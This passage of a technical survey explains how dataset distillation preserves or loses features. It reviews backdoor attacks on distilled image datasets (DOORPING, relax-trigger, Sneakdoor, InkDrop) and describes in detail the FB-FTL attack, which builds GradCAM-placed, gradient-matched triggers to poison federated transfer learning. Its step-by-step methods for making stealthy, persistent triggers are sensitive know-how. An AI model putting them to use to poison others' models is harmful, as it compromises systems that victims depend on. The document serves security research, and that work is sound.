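Cui and colleagues corrupted 95% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class, using a different kind of corruption for each class, such as Gaussian noise or motion blur. This hurt training on the full dataset more than training on distilled images. They suggest this is because distillation blends many photographs, which blurs the result anyway and lets random disturbances cancel out.

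Lu and colleagues went further and gave every training image a kind of corruption specific to its class. Compared with training on unbiased images, this lowered accuracy on an unbiased test set from 73.8% to 24.6% for the full dataset, but only from 49.5% to 33.3% for images distilled with DSA. Images distilled with distribution matching reached 36.7%, so both distilled sets were better for training than the full dataset. When 80% or fewer of the images had their class's corruption, the full dataset gave much higher accuracy than the distilled images.

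The label "noise and blur" is too narrow for these experiments, though, because the ten corruptions that Lu and colleagues used include snow, fog and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. Neither group's main results separate the types of corruption, so distillation may remove speckle but keep an overall change in brightness. The averaging argument applies only to disturbances that vary between photographs. A uniform tint does not cancel out, and the experiments with coloured digits confirm that it survives.

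### A theorem for tasks with a few relevant directions

Kinoshita and colleagues proved a result that gives these observations some theoretical support. They studied a type of task called a multi-index model, in which the answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs:

$$y=\sigma^*\big(\langle\beta_1,x\rangle,\dots,\langle\beta_r,x\rangle\big)+\epsilon$$

The input $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates, the vectors $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_r$ are the $r$ relevant directions, $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Learning is difficult because $d$ may be large and the relevant directions can't be identified from the inputs alone.

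The network has two layers and a width of $L$ hidden units. Distillation proceeds in two stages. The first produces synthetic points for training the hidden layer with gradient matching, and the second handles the output layer. The main theorem concerns the first stage. A synthetic point that starts in a random position $\tilde x^{(0)}$ moves, with high probability, to

$$\tilde x^{(1)}\;\propto\; H\tilde x^{(0)}+\text{smaller terms},\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big]$$

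where $f^*$ is the true function without the noise and $H$ is the average matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction that the answer ignores, $f^*$ is constant and its second derivatives are zero, so multiplying by $H$ removes that part of the point.

Suppose there are three coordinates and $H$ has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal. A synthetic point that starts at $(1,1,1)$ moves towards $(4,1,0)$, where the irrelevant third coordinate is gone and the first is four times the second. In this example, strong cues grow relative to weak ones, much as colour did relative to shape, although that comparison is an analogy and not part of the theorem.

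About $r^2$ such points are enough to train the hidden layer, and a single point can be enough when $r=1$. Each point takes $d$ numbers to store, and the output layer takes another $L$, so the total memory cost is

$$\tilde\Theta(r^2d+L)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Storing the network itself would take about $dL$ numbers. With $d=3{,}072$ (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), $r=5$ and $L=10{,}000$, the first expression comes to about 87,000 and the second to about 31 million, leaving aside constants.

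In a small simulation with $d=10$ and $r=1$, Kinoshita and colleagues distilled one point for the hidden layer and reused it for a different function of the same direction. They had to retrain only the output layer, which took few examples. The distilled point had evidently captured the relevant direction rather than one particular function of it. This is encouraging for an attacker in federated transfer learning, where the head keeps changing after the attacker makes the trigger.

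The theorem covers a much simpler setting than image classification, however. It assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, unlike the pixels of a photograph, that the task is regression, and that only one hidden layer learns features. The proof also requires the number of training examples to grow at least as fast as $d^4$. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 90 trillion examples, ignoring constant factors, although Kinoshita and colleagues expect that better proofs can lower the exponent. They suggest that the argument extends to deeper networks if one treats all the later layers as a single output function, but they do not claim to have analysed such networks.

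The theorem is only partly comparable with the bias experiments because, before training, the procedure subtracts from the answers their average and their linear dependence on the inputs. The overall redness of an image is a linear function of its pixels, so the theorem leaves out the simplest part of a colour cue, which a network would probably learn first.

As evidence from real data, Kinoshita and colleagues point out that distillation works best on datasets with a low intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. The estimates are about 13 for handwritten digits, 19 for photographs of house numbers and 26 for CIFAR-10, and accuracy with 500 distilled images is 98%, 82% and 54% respectively. Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of dimension from other differences in difficulty. Kinoshita and colleagues also say that their theorem confirms the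 finding about early training. The theorem places the discovery of the relevant directions in the first training stage, but it cannot show which visual features those directions would be.

### How fragile the surviving features are

A network can classify well using features that a tiny change to the image destroys. In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained networks on distilled CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a small change to the pixels that increases the loss. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. Across six ordinary distillation methods, only 2–12% of predictions stayed correct.

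For the original form of gradient matching, the results were:

| Distilled images per class | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 53.2% | 3.7% |

As the distilled set grew, the networks learned more but lost almost all of it under attack. It is less clear how much of this weakness comes from distillation. Lai and colleagues note that networks trained on full datasets are vulnerable in a similar way, and Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BEARD*, cite earlier work that suggested distillation might even improve robustness. They built a benchmark with six distillation methods and several attacks because earlier evaluations had been too narrow. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, argue by contrast that heavy compression can reduce the variety of the training images and leave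 smaller margins. The margin is the lead of the correct class's score over its nearest rival, which an attack must eliminate to succeed.

Lai and colleagues also produced distilled images that made networks somewhat more robust. They smoothed the training histories of networks trained on attacked images, then distilled from those histories. With 50 images per class, accuracy under attack rose to 10.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs was 62.9%. They then passed robust and ordinary distilled images through an ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Its features clearly separated the classes for the ordinary images, which came from two trajectory-matching methods, but not for the robust ones. An attacker targeting an ordinary extractor thus has little reason to distil robust features, since that extractor may respond to them less.

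All these attacks altered the test photographs and left the distilled images alone, so they do not measure how well a trigger would survive damage to its own pixels. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they clipped the BPTT images to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. Distillation treats pixels as unrestricted numbers, and many end up outside that range. Clipping them reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the images from 58% to 44%. A trigger in an ordinary image file has to stay within the range. An attacker can impose the limit during optimisation, which should reduce accuracy less than clipping afterwards, but this leaves the optimiser fewer ways to match the gradients.

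Distilled images also combine badly with real ones during training. Adding 2 to 50 photographs per class to ten distilled images per class lowered accuracy in some cases, and Yang and colleagues saw similar behaviour on two other datasets and with newer distillation methods. This result provides little evidence about whether poisoning will work. Poisoned training data also mixes real and distilled pixels, but its real images far outnumber the altered ones, and the attacker aims to tie one pattern to one label.

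### Why distilled data transfers poorly between architectures

A dataset distilled with one architecture often trains others poorly. Lai and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 images, one per class, that trajectory matching had produced with a small convolutional network. The original network reached 38.6% accuracy, ResNet-18 28.2%, VGG-11 25.4% and AlexNet 17.2%, compared with 10% for chance.

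The likely cause is that the optimiser adjusts pixels to produce the right gradients in one particular network. Many different images can do this, and most of them need not work elsewhere. An experiment that Yang and colleagues ran on BPTT supports this explanation. They started the optimisation either from random noise or from real photographs. On the original architecture, both starting points gave equally good training sets. On other architectures they did not:

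| Architecture trained on the BPTT images | Started from noise | Started from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| VGG | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Vision transformer | 20.6% | 25.9% |

Each figure is the best result from 1,000 searches over training settings, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap. The images that started from noise came out almost grey, while those that started from photographs kept visible features of objects. Since both sets trained the original network equally well, some of what a distilled image contains must be specific to the network used to make it. Photographs contribute patterns that also help train other networks.

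Kinoshita and colleagues describe a similar division in their theory. They interpret the images from the first stage as a record of the task's structure, which other networks might reuse, and the images from the second stage as specific to one architecture. Their proofs do not cover transfer between architectures, so this interpretation does not follow from the theorem.

Poor transfer matters less for triggers than for the networks in these figures, which were trained only on distilled images. A victim's extractor has already learned from photographs and only has to recognise the trigger. Recognition transferred much better in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where networks of four architectures could classify images distilled with one. Recognition was weaker for images distilled by gradient matching than for those distilled by BPTT or trajectory matching. FB-FTL avoids the need for transfer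 by distilling with the victim's own extractor.

### What to expect of a distilled trigger

A trigger distilled from the class "bird" should therefore favour whatever most photographs of birds have in common, including colours and backgrounds, and is unlikely to look like a small bird. It has room for much less than one full image, so it cannot separately represent birds in flight, birds on grass and close-ups of heads. Such a trigger can push images towards the wrong class when classes share a background. Yang and colleagues found distilled images of both birds and planes whose influence centred on the sky, so a patch of blue might push a photograph of a truck towards either class. Matching the gradients of a single class does not penalise such overlaps.

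Texture may also survive condensation, although none of these experiments isolates it. A convolutional filter's gradient does not record where a pattern occurs, so repeated feathers or grass could produce much of the same gradient as a complete animal. They would also fit more easily into a small region.

How much of the trigger consists of colour should depend on the victim's network. The network trained on all the coloured digits still classified about 95% of them correctly when colour was no help, so it must have relied mainly on shape. A trigger that carried only the target's colour would probably not change its prediction. Distilling with that same network reduces the risk of producing such a trigger, because a colour that its features barely respond to contributes little to the gradient that the trigger has to match.

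## What happens to triggers when a poisoned dataset is distilled

A photograph contains many features, so it is hard to tell which ones a distilled image has kept. A trigger is easier to track because it is a known pattern. An experimenter can add it to some of the training images, distil the dataset, train a network on the synthetic images alone, and check whether the network still responds to the pattern. Several groups have run this test since 2023 to study attacks on people who buy or share distilled datasets, but their results are also evidence about which features distillation keeps.

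### A small white square usually disappears

In their NAIVEATTACK, Liu and colleagues put a white 2-by-2-pixel square in the corner of 1% of the training images, each 32 pixels wide, and labeled those images as the target class. They then distilled the dataset to ten synthetic images per class, using either meta-model matching or gradient matching, and trained a new network on the result.

The other attack, DOORPING, changes the trigger during distillation. Each time the procedure has trained its network on the synthetic images, the attacker adjusts the trigger's four pixels until they strongly activate one neuron in the second-to-last layer. The attacker then pastes the new trigger onto 1% of the real images, and the procedure updates the synthetic images to match.

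The table gives the results with AlexNet. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

| Dataset | Distillation method | Square: ASR | Square: clean accuracy | DOORPING: ASR | DOORPING: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Meta-model matching | 10.3% | 86.7% | 100% | 86.8% |
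| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient matching | 11.8% | 75.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta-model matching | 69.2% | 64.6% | 99.9% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 13.3% | 35.8% | 100% | 36.4% |
| STL-10 | Meta-model matching | 12.3% | 42.8% | 99.9% | 43.8% |
| STL-10 | Gradient matching | 9.8% | 30.5% | 81.1% | 31.7% |
| SVHN | Meta-model matching | 79.7% | 72.9% | 97.0% | 75.9% |
| SVHN | Gradient matching | 33.3% | 41.2% | 69.3% | 41.9% |

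An ASR near 10% means that the trigger no longer works, because networks trained on clean distilled data gave the target label to 4–12% of triggered images. With a smaller convolutional network, DOORPING's ASR was at least 98% in all eight combinations. With the same network, the square worked well only on SVHN, where its ASR was 71.2% for meta-model matching and 43.0% for gradient matching. Across both networks, the square's ASR was below 14% in 11 of 16 combinations.

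Averaging probably explains much of the loss. If the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images come evenly from all ten classes, 450 of them are relabelled from other classes, and about 9% of the images with the target label contain the square. A synthetic image that imitates the average of these images has a corner only slightly brighter than usual. By contrast, in the coloured-digit experiments, where distillation amplified a bias, up to 95% of the images in a class shared the colour.

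A trigger square can survive distillation if it is larger or added to more images. On Fashion-MNIST with AlexNet and meta-model matching, widening the square from two pixels to three raised the ASR from 10.3% to 72.9%, and a width of four raised it to 92.9%. On STL-10 the same widening had almost no effect, but poisoning half of the images brought the ASR to 99.0%.

### Why DOORPING's trigger persists

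DOORPING doesn't use the target class to make its trigger. Liu and colleagues choose the neuron by the total size of its connection weights, whatever the target is, and rely on the false labels to link the trigger to that class. The trigger's advantage over the square is that it produces a strong response in the network, which presumably gives it a large influence on the synthetic images even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Spreading the effect over more neurons weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and meta-model matching, the ASR fell from 99.9% with one neuron to 66.5% with five and 44.0% with ten.

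The synthetic images seem to make the network sensitive to a range of related patterns rather than one exact trigger. Liu and colleagues saved the triggers from different stages of distillation and tried them all on the final network. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, triggers from the tenth epoch had an ASR of 100% on a network trained on the images from epoch 400.

DOORPING failed when gradient matching had only one synthetic image per class. Its attack success rate was 9–28% across the four datasets and two networks, but stayed above 99% when meta-model matching was used with one image per class. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the failure. Gradient matching with one image normally leaves its network untrained, so the attacker may have had only random neurons to work with.

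Liu and colleagues also tried a trigger that began as a random test photograph of an aeroplane, the target class. During distillation, they optimised it to activate chosen neurons strongly while fading towards black. This nearly invisible trigger outperformed the white square in most cases but never outperformed DOORPING. The experiment cannot show whether starting from an aeroplane helped, because they did not test a trigger that began as a photograph of something else and was optimised the same way.

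### A kernel theory of survival

Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, proposed a theory of why some triggers survive. They studied a form of meta-model matching called kernel inducing points, which replaces the trained network with a formula. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two images are. With synthetic images $X_S$ and their labels $Y_S$, the prediction for an image $x$ is

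$$f_S(x)^\top = k(x,X_S)\,\big[k(X_S,X_S)+N_S\lambda I\big]^{-1}Y_S$$

where $N_S$ is the number of synthetic images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ penalises complicated fits. Roughly, an image receives the labels of the synthetic images it resembles. The kernel in their experiments approximates the training of a very wide three-layer network.

Suppose the poisoned dataset has $N_A$ clean images and $N_B$ triggered ones. Chung and colleagues bound the expected error on either kind by three terms:

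$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{N_A+N_B}{N}\Big[L_{\text{projection}}+L_{\text{conflict}}\Big]+\text{generalisation gap}$$

Here $N$ is $N_A$ for the error on clean images and $N_B$ for the error on triggered ones. If 1% of the images contain the trigger, the multiplier for their error is 100, so the bound is looser for triggered images than for clean ones.

The **conflict loss** is the error of a model fitted to the whole poisoned dataset, before any distillation. It is high when similar images have different labels. Take one clean image with the label +1 and its triggered copy with the label −1. Let each image have a similarity of 1 to itself and $c$ to the other, and write $\mu$ for the total penalty $2\lambda$. The formula then leaves a fraction

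$$\frac{\mu}{1-c+\mu}$$

of each label unexplained. With $\mu=0.1$, a tiny trigger that leaves the images 99% similar gives a fraction of 0.91 and a squared error of 0.83. A trigger that lowers the similarity to 0.5 gives 0.17 and 0.03. The term thus rewards a trigger that the kernel can easily detect. It should also reward closeness to the target class, since a triggered image that resembles genuine target images has the same label as they do.

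The **projection loss** measures the information lost when a few synthetic images replace the full dataset. Chung and colleagues bound it by the distance, measured with the kernel, between each training image and the nearest combination of synthetic images. A trigger keeps this loss low if it consists of features the synthetic images can represent.

The **generalisation gap** is the difference between the error on the poisoned training data and the error on new images. The bound on this gap grows with the greatest distance between any two triggered images. Enlarging an opaque square of any colour makes triggered images more alike, and a square that covers the whole image makes them identical.

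### How well the theory fits the experiments

Chung and colleagues first tested the effect of trigger size with white squares, which they call simple-trigger. With CIFAR-10 condensed to 100 images, the ASR was 65.7% for a width of two pixels, 90.6% for four, 98.3% for eight and 100% for 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 41.5% and 41.8%, compared with 42.6% without a trigger. The trend agrees with the theory, but a 32-pixel square covers the whole image and leaves no original object for the trigger to override, so the 100% shows only that the model recognises a white square.

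Their other trigger, relax-trigger, covers the whole image at 30% opacity, so the object stays visible. Chung and colleagues say that the distance between triggered images drops to 30% of its original value, but their blending formula gives 70%. Because the generalisation gap shrinks less with this trigger, they optimised the pattern to lower the conflict and projection losses. To simplify the calculation, they measured the projection loss against images distilled from the clean dataset. This pushes the trigger towards features that ordinary condensation already keeps, though not those of the target class in particular.

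A comparison with plain white at the same opacity shows the effect of the optimisation:

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR without distillation | ASR after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain white | 95.5% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised | 99.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Plain white | 99.4% | 62.7% |
| Traffic signs | Optimised | 99.8% | 95.3% |

Both triggers were easy to learn from the full dataset, and a large gap between them appeared only after distillation. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the optimised trigger suits distillation in particular. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, because the undistilled ones come from a convolutional network and the distilled ones from the kernel formula. Chung and colleagues did not measure the three terms or optimise the conflict and projection losses separately, so it is unclear which of the two losses produced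 the gain.

The theory holds less well for ordinary networks. When a ResNet was trained on the 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate of the eight-pixel square fell from 98.3% to 13.4%, and that of the optimised trigger fell from 100% to 42.1%. With 500 distilled images, the optimised trigger recovered to 90.9%. In a test with distribution matching and a small fully connected network, the simple trigger reached 77.0% and the optimised one 76.0%.

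### Triggers aimed at a neighbouring class

More recent attacks try to make the trigger hard to see by exploiting closeness between classes. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) first distils the clean dataset and trains a network on the result. It takes the two classes this network confuses most often and makes one the source and the other the target. A second network, the generator, then learns to add a faint change to each source image so that a classifier predicts the target class. The attacker relabels some of the altered images, mixes them into the target class and distils that class again.

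A generator makes a different trigger for each image. The triggers depend on the target class only indirectly, through the classifier that the generator is trained to fool. The attack success rate was at least 97% on five datasets when they were distilled with gradient matching and with three forms of distribution matching.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of classes mattered. On CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, the ASR was 99.5% for an arbitrary pair of classes and 98.9% for the most confused pair. (They describe the ASR as slightly lower without the selection, but by their own figures it was slightly higher.) Using the most confused pair raised clean accuracy from 59.1% to 62.6% and the structural similarity between clean and triggered images from 0.13 to 0.66, where 1 means identical. Choosing easily confused classes therefore made the attack less conspicuous but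 didn't help the trigger survive, although both ASRs were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

Their theory is about concealment as well. For distribution matching, it bounds the distance between a clean and a poisoned distilled dataset:

$$\text{MMD}(S_{\text{clean}},S_{\text{poison}})\;\le\;K\rho\,(\gamma\varepsilon+\delta)$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the trigger, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any source image's features to the nearest features of the target class. $K$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the network and the distillation procedure. If the two classes are close, the poison changes the distilled images less. The bound does not guarantee that the remaining change is enough to create a backdoor.

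*InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the target class more directly. The attacker chooses a target class, then looks for the source class whose predictions lie closest to it. The attack keeps the source images to which a trained network already assigns the highest probability of being the target. A generator learns to alter these images so that their features move towards those of genuine target images and away from those of clean source images. Further penalties keep the changes faint. One of them is on LPIPS, which uses a network's activations to measure how different two images look. The ASR was 93–100% across five datasets and three forms of distribution matching.

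These scores may include some errors not caused by a backdoor. Both generators learn to fool a network that has no backdoor, so another clean network might make some of the same mistakes. Testing a model trained on clean distilled data with the same altered images would show how high the ASR is without a backdoor, but neither paper's main comparison includes this test.

An AAAI 2026 paper, which first appeared as the preprint *Dark Distillation*, describes a further attack, which needs no original photographs. The attacker takes a dataset that someone else has distilled, trains a model on it and reconstructs an "archetype" of each class from that model. These archetypes can contain only what the model learned from the distilled images. The attack uses them in place of the missing photographs to carry the backdoor, so its success does not show that a trigger made of target-class features would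 survive better than other triggers.

### Does closeness to the target class help a trigger survive?

Yang and colleagues tested the older attacks alongside their own two. The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASR) across CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs) with three forms of distribution matching.

| Attack | What the trigger is made of | Use of the target class | ASR after distillation |
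|---|---|---|---|
| NAIVEATTACK | Fixed patch | Label only | 4–12% |
| Simple-trigger | Plain white | Label only | 5–67% |
| DOORPING | Pixels that activate one neuron | Label only | 6–100% |
| Relax-trigger | Pattern fitted to the kernel's losses | Through the labels in the conflict loss | 52–100% |
| Sneakdoor | Faint change to each image | Through a classifier's prediction | 97–100% |
| InkDrop | Faint change to each image | Through prediction and features | 93–100% |

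The attacks that make the most use of the target class have the most consistent results, but a trigger can survive distillation without resembling the target. Relax-trigger, which does not aim at the target's features, is almost as consistent. It reached at least 94% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 52% in the other, CIFAR-10 with improved distribution matching (IDM). DOORPING, which uses no features from the target class, sometimes reached 100%.

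The comparison also confounds closeness with optimisation, because the two weakest attacks use fixed patterns while the other four fit the trigger to a network or kernel. Sneakdoor and InkDrop also differ from the older attacks in altering each image separately and working on a source class chosen because it is vulnerable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sneakdoor might do worse if the attacker had to turn one particular class into another, such as a stop sign into a speed limit sign.

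The figures for DOORPING deserve some caution. Liu and colleagues found an ASR of 81–98% on STL-10 with gradient matching, whereas the Sneakdoor experiments found 23% with more synthetic images. Chung and colleagues report 80% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what eight complete successes and two complete failures would give. For Tiny-ImageNet with IDM, the Sneakdoor paper gives DOORPING an ASR of 8.9% and the InkDrop paper gives 100%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The two papers otherwise agree on the figures they both report for the older attacks.

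None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which would optimise two triggers equally hard, with the same size and visibility, one towards the features of the target class and the other towards equally strong features unrelated to it. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that small fixed patterns tend to vanish, while patterns fitted to the network's responses often survive.

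Sneakdoor's backdoors seem to transfer between architectures less reliably with gradient matching than with distribution matching. When Yang and colleagues trained other networks on the distilled images, the ASR exceeded 90% in 21 of 27 cases with distribution matching but in only one of nine with gradient matching, and in one case it was zero. They attribute this to the lower quality of the images distilled by gradient matching. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, DOORPING backdoors in images distilled by gradient matching with the small convolutional network reached an ASR of 100% on both AlexNet and VGG.

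FB-FTL avoids this problem, since its trigger never has to survive a later distillation.

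## How the condensed class becomes a trigger

FB-FTL uses gradient matching to fill part of a photograph with features of the target class. The attacker picks the part that mattered most to the network's original decision, so the trigger hides evidence for the original class while adding evidence for the target class. Arazzi and colleagues first described the attack in a 2024 preprint. Their 2026 journal version adds step-by-step algorithms, an application to text, and a remark on how strong the attacker must be.

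### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker is one of the clients in federated transfer learning. Besides its own private data, it can access the public dataset, the frozen model, and the gradients and activations of every layer. Arazzi and colleagues intend this worst case as an upper bound on how well such an attack could work. They allow the attacker to control any minority of the clients, but in their standard set-up it controls one of ten.

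The attack also needs real images of the target class. These were easy to get in the experiments because Arazzi and colleagues set aside half of each training set as the "public" data, so the public and private images had the same classes and looked alike. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is idealised. If a real public dataset lacked the target class, the attacker would have to supply their own examples.

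The client makes the triggers before federated training starts, so the server could not notice any delay. The client's updates also contain as many numbers as any other client's.

### Finding the region that decides the class

To choose where the trigger goes, the attacker computes a saliency map, which shows how much each region of the image contributes to the model's decision. FB-FTL uses GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* to explain the decisions of convolutional networks.

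A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which records where in the image one kind of feature appears. Let $A_k(u)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $u$, let $Z$ be the number of positions, and let $s$ be the score of class $c$ before the softmax. GradCAM first gives each channel a weight:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(u)}$$

The weight is positive if a stronger response in that channel would raise the score of class $c$. The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

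$$I(u)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_k\,A_k(u)\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

For example, a layer might have two channels and four positions in a two-by-two grid. The first channel has a weight of 0.5 and activations of 2 and 4 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. The second has a weight of −0.5 and activations of 0 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. The weighted sums are 1 and 1.5 in the top row and −1.5 and −0.5 in the bottom row. Setting the negatives to zero and dividing by the largest value gives 0.67 and 1 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row.

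The attacker turns the map into a mask $M$ with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The mask is 1 wherever the map exceeds $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 selects the top half of the image and a threshold of 0.8 selects only the top right quarter.

Arazzi and colleagues write in one place that the threshold $\tau$ applies to the channel weights $w_k$, which they say lie between 0 and 1, but in their formula for the mask they apply it to the map. A channel weight has no position in the image and can be negative, so presumably they scale the map to the range 0 to 1 and threshold that. They don't specify which class the map explains, though their aim of covering the original features implies the original class.

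The map has only as many positions as the layer it comes from, so it has to be enlarged to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues got maps of 14 by 14 positions from the last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet. FB-FTL's main experiments use ResNet-18, which in its standard form shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so the final map would have a single position and could not locate anything. Arazzi and colleagues show maps that pick out a region, so they must have enlarged the images, modified the network or used an earlier layer. An earlier layer gives a finer map, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower ResNet layers are much worse at distinguishing between classes.

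### Filling the region with the target class

The attacker replaces the masked pixels with random noise and then optimises the noise. The triggered image $\tilde B$ follows the earlier formula for pasting a patch onto a photograph $B$, except that the pattern consists of trainable pixels $\delta$ and the mask depends on the photograph.

At each iteration, the attacker draws photographs from classes other than the target, computes their masks and inserts $\delta$. The attacker gives these images the target label, computes the gradient of the loss on them and on a batch of real target-class images, and adjusts $\delta$ to increase the cosine between the two gradients. The network's weights and the pixels outside the mask do not change. The mask is computed from the unaltered photograph, so it stays the same as $\delta$ changes.

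Arazzi and colleagues do not say which layers' gradients they match. Their notation covers all the weights of the pre-trained model, and they note that VGG16 has more parameters to match, which suggests that they include the convolutional layers. Freezing those layers does not prevent this, because the attacker can compute a gradient without updating the weights.

Suppose a network sees four positions in an image and averages their features, as ResNet-18 normally does before its head. A dog fills one position and gives 8 units of "dog" there, so the average is 2. A trigger that gives 6 units of "bird" at one position adds an average of 1.5. Placed in an empty corner, it leaves the dog ahead by 2 to 1.5. Placed over the dog, the same trigger gives 0 for "dog" and 1.5 for "bird", and the prediction changes. (In a real network, neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image,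 so covering an object rarely removes all trace of it.)

The malicious client labels the finished images as the target class and adds them to its clean data. The clean images maintain the model's accuracy on its ordinary task, and the poisoned ones make up 1% of the client's data in the standard set-up. The client then updates the head through ordinary local training, and the server combines that update with those from the other clients.

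Arazzi and colleagues argue that this trigger disturbs the head less than a patch does. If a dog photograph with a small square is labeled "bird", the dog is still visible, and a head that cannot detect the square learns to associate dogs with birds, which lowers its accuracy on clean photographs. In FB-FTL, the trigger covers most of the dog and produces features that the head already associates with birds, so the false label conflicts less with what the head has learned.

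To use the backdoor later, the attacker makes triggered images with its local copy of the model and the public data, so it needs the image as a file before the victim's model classifies it. The algorithms use the original pre-trained model, but federated training has changed the local copy's head. Arazzi and colleagues do not explain whether the attacker optimises the triggers again with the new head.

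### What changes from ordinary condensation

Zhao and colleagues designed gradient matching to make a small dataset that could train new networks. FB-FTL still compares gradients but changes almost everything else in the method, which should affect the features the pixels capture.

Ordinary condensation uses a succession of networks, and Kim and colleagues found that condensing with several sets of weights produced images that worked better across different networks. FB-FTL uses only the victim's pre-trained model, so it loses that generality. Its trigger should therefore contain patterns to which this extractor responds strongly, even if they produce little response in another network or mean little to a person.

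A single trained network can also misrepresent the class, because the images it classifies with least confidence dominate the gradient. *CAFE* (2022), which proposes matching features instead of gradients, reports that late in training the synthetic images are heavily biased towards a few such images, which tend to be difficult or atypical. A trigger for "bird" might therefore reflect oddly photographed birds more than ordinary ones.

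This problem may have been mild in the experiments on FB-FTL. Arazzi and colleagues pre-trained their models for only ten epochs and call the result suboptimal because federated training later added 10% to 20% to the accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that condensation worked best at this same stage, though they tested it on ten ImageNet classes with roughly 1,200 images each. Ten epochs meant about 120,000 image presentations in their test, and 250,000 for half of CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the networks and learning rates differed. Still, the attacked extractors seem to have been much closer to the favourable stage than an extractor that a company had trained to completion.

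Confining the synthetic pixels to part of a real photograph changes what they need to contain. Assume again that the network averages features over positions. If the trigger covers a share $a$ of the positions, the features of the whole image are

$$h=a\,t+(1-a)\,r$$

where $t$ is the trigger's average feature vector and $r$ is that of the rest of the photograph. Gradient matching pushes $h$ towards the direction of the target's features, so the trigger has to supply whatever $r$ lacks. If the target is "bird" and the photograph shows a plane against the sky, the sky already contributes features that many bird photographs have. The trigger can spend its pixels on other features. On a photograph of a truck in a street, it would have to make up for the missing sky as well.

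The trigger can also make its features so strong that the rest of the photograph has little effect. Cosine similarity does not penalise this because it ignores the length of a vector. Optimisation can therefore favour exaggerated, high-contrast versions of the target's features, within the pixel range.

The last difference is the purpose of the pixels. A network trained on a synthetic dataset has to learn from it how a class varies and where the class ends. A trigger only has to make an already trained network classify the image containing it as the target class, so one strong, typical pattern may be enough. But the matching loss measures only similarity to the target class, so a trigger can match the gradients fairly well and still fail to change the prediction.

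The attacker could optimise the pixels directly for a high probability of the target class. Arazzi and colleagues prefer gradient matching because it uses representative examples of the class, which they think makes the trigger more stable and harder to filter out. This is plausible because a network's score for a class can rise for reasons that have little to do with the class's usual features. However, they did not test FB-FTL with the direct objective, so the benefit of distillation has not been measured.

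### Making the trigger less visible

Because the basic trigger sits on the subject of the photograph, it usually spoils the picture. Arazzi and colleagues note that an automatic check could flag such images as outliers, and that a very strong alteration begins to resemble ordinary data poisoning. They therefore tested a version that adds a penalty for visible change:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{1-\cos(G_B,\,G_T)}_{\text{distance between gradients}}+\lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(\tilde B,\,B)$$

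Here $G_B$ and $G_T$ are the gradients from the triggered images and the real target images, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. InkDrop also penalises visible difference, as measured by LPIPS. LPIPS compares the two images' activations in a standard network such as VGG or AlexNet, and agrees fairly well with human judgement.

Gradient matching pushes the victim's features from "dog" towards "bird", while the LPIPS term penalises changes in another network's features. The optimiser should therefore favour changes that affect the victim's features much more than the LPIPS network's. This should make recognisable pieces of a bird less likely and faint patterns specific to the victim more likely. The trigger would probably be harder to hide if the victim's extractor were similar to the LPIPS network, though nobody has tested this.

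In the experiments, the penalty lowered the LPIPS value by 64–86%, depending on the dataset. The triggers' colours also matched the surrounding image better.

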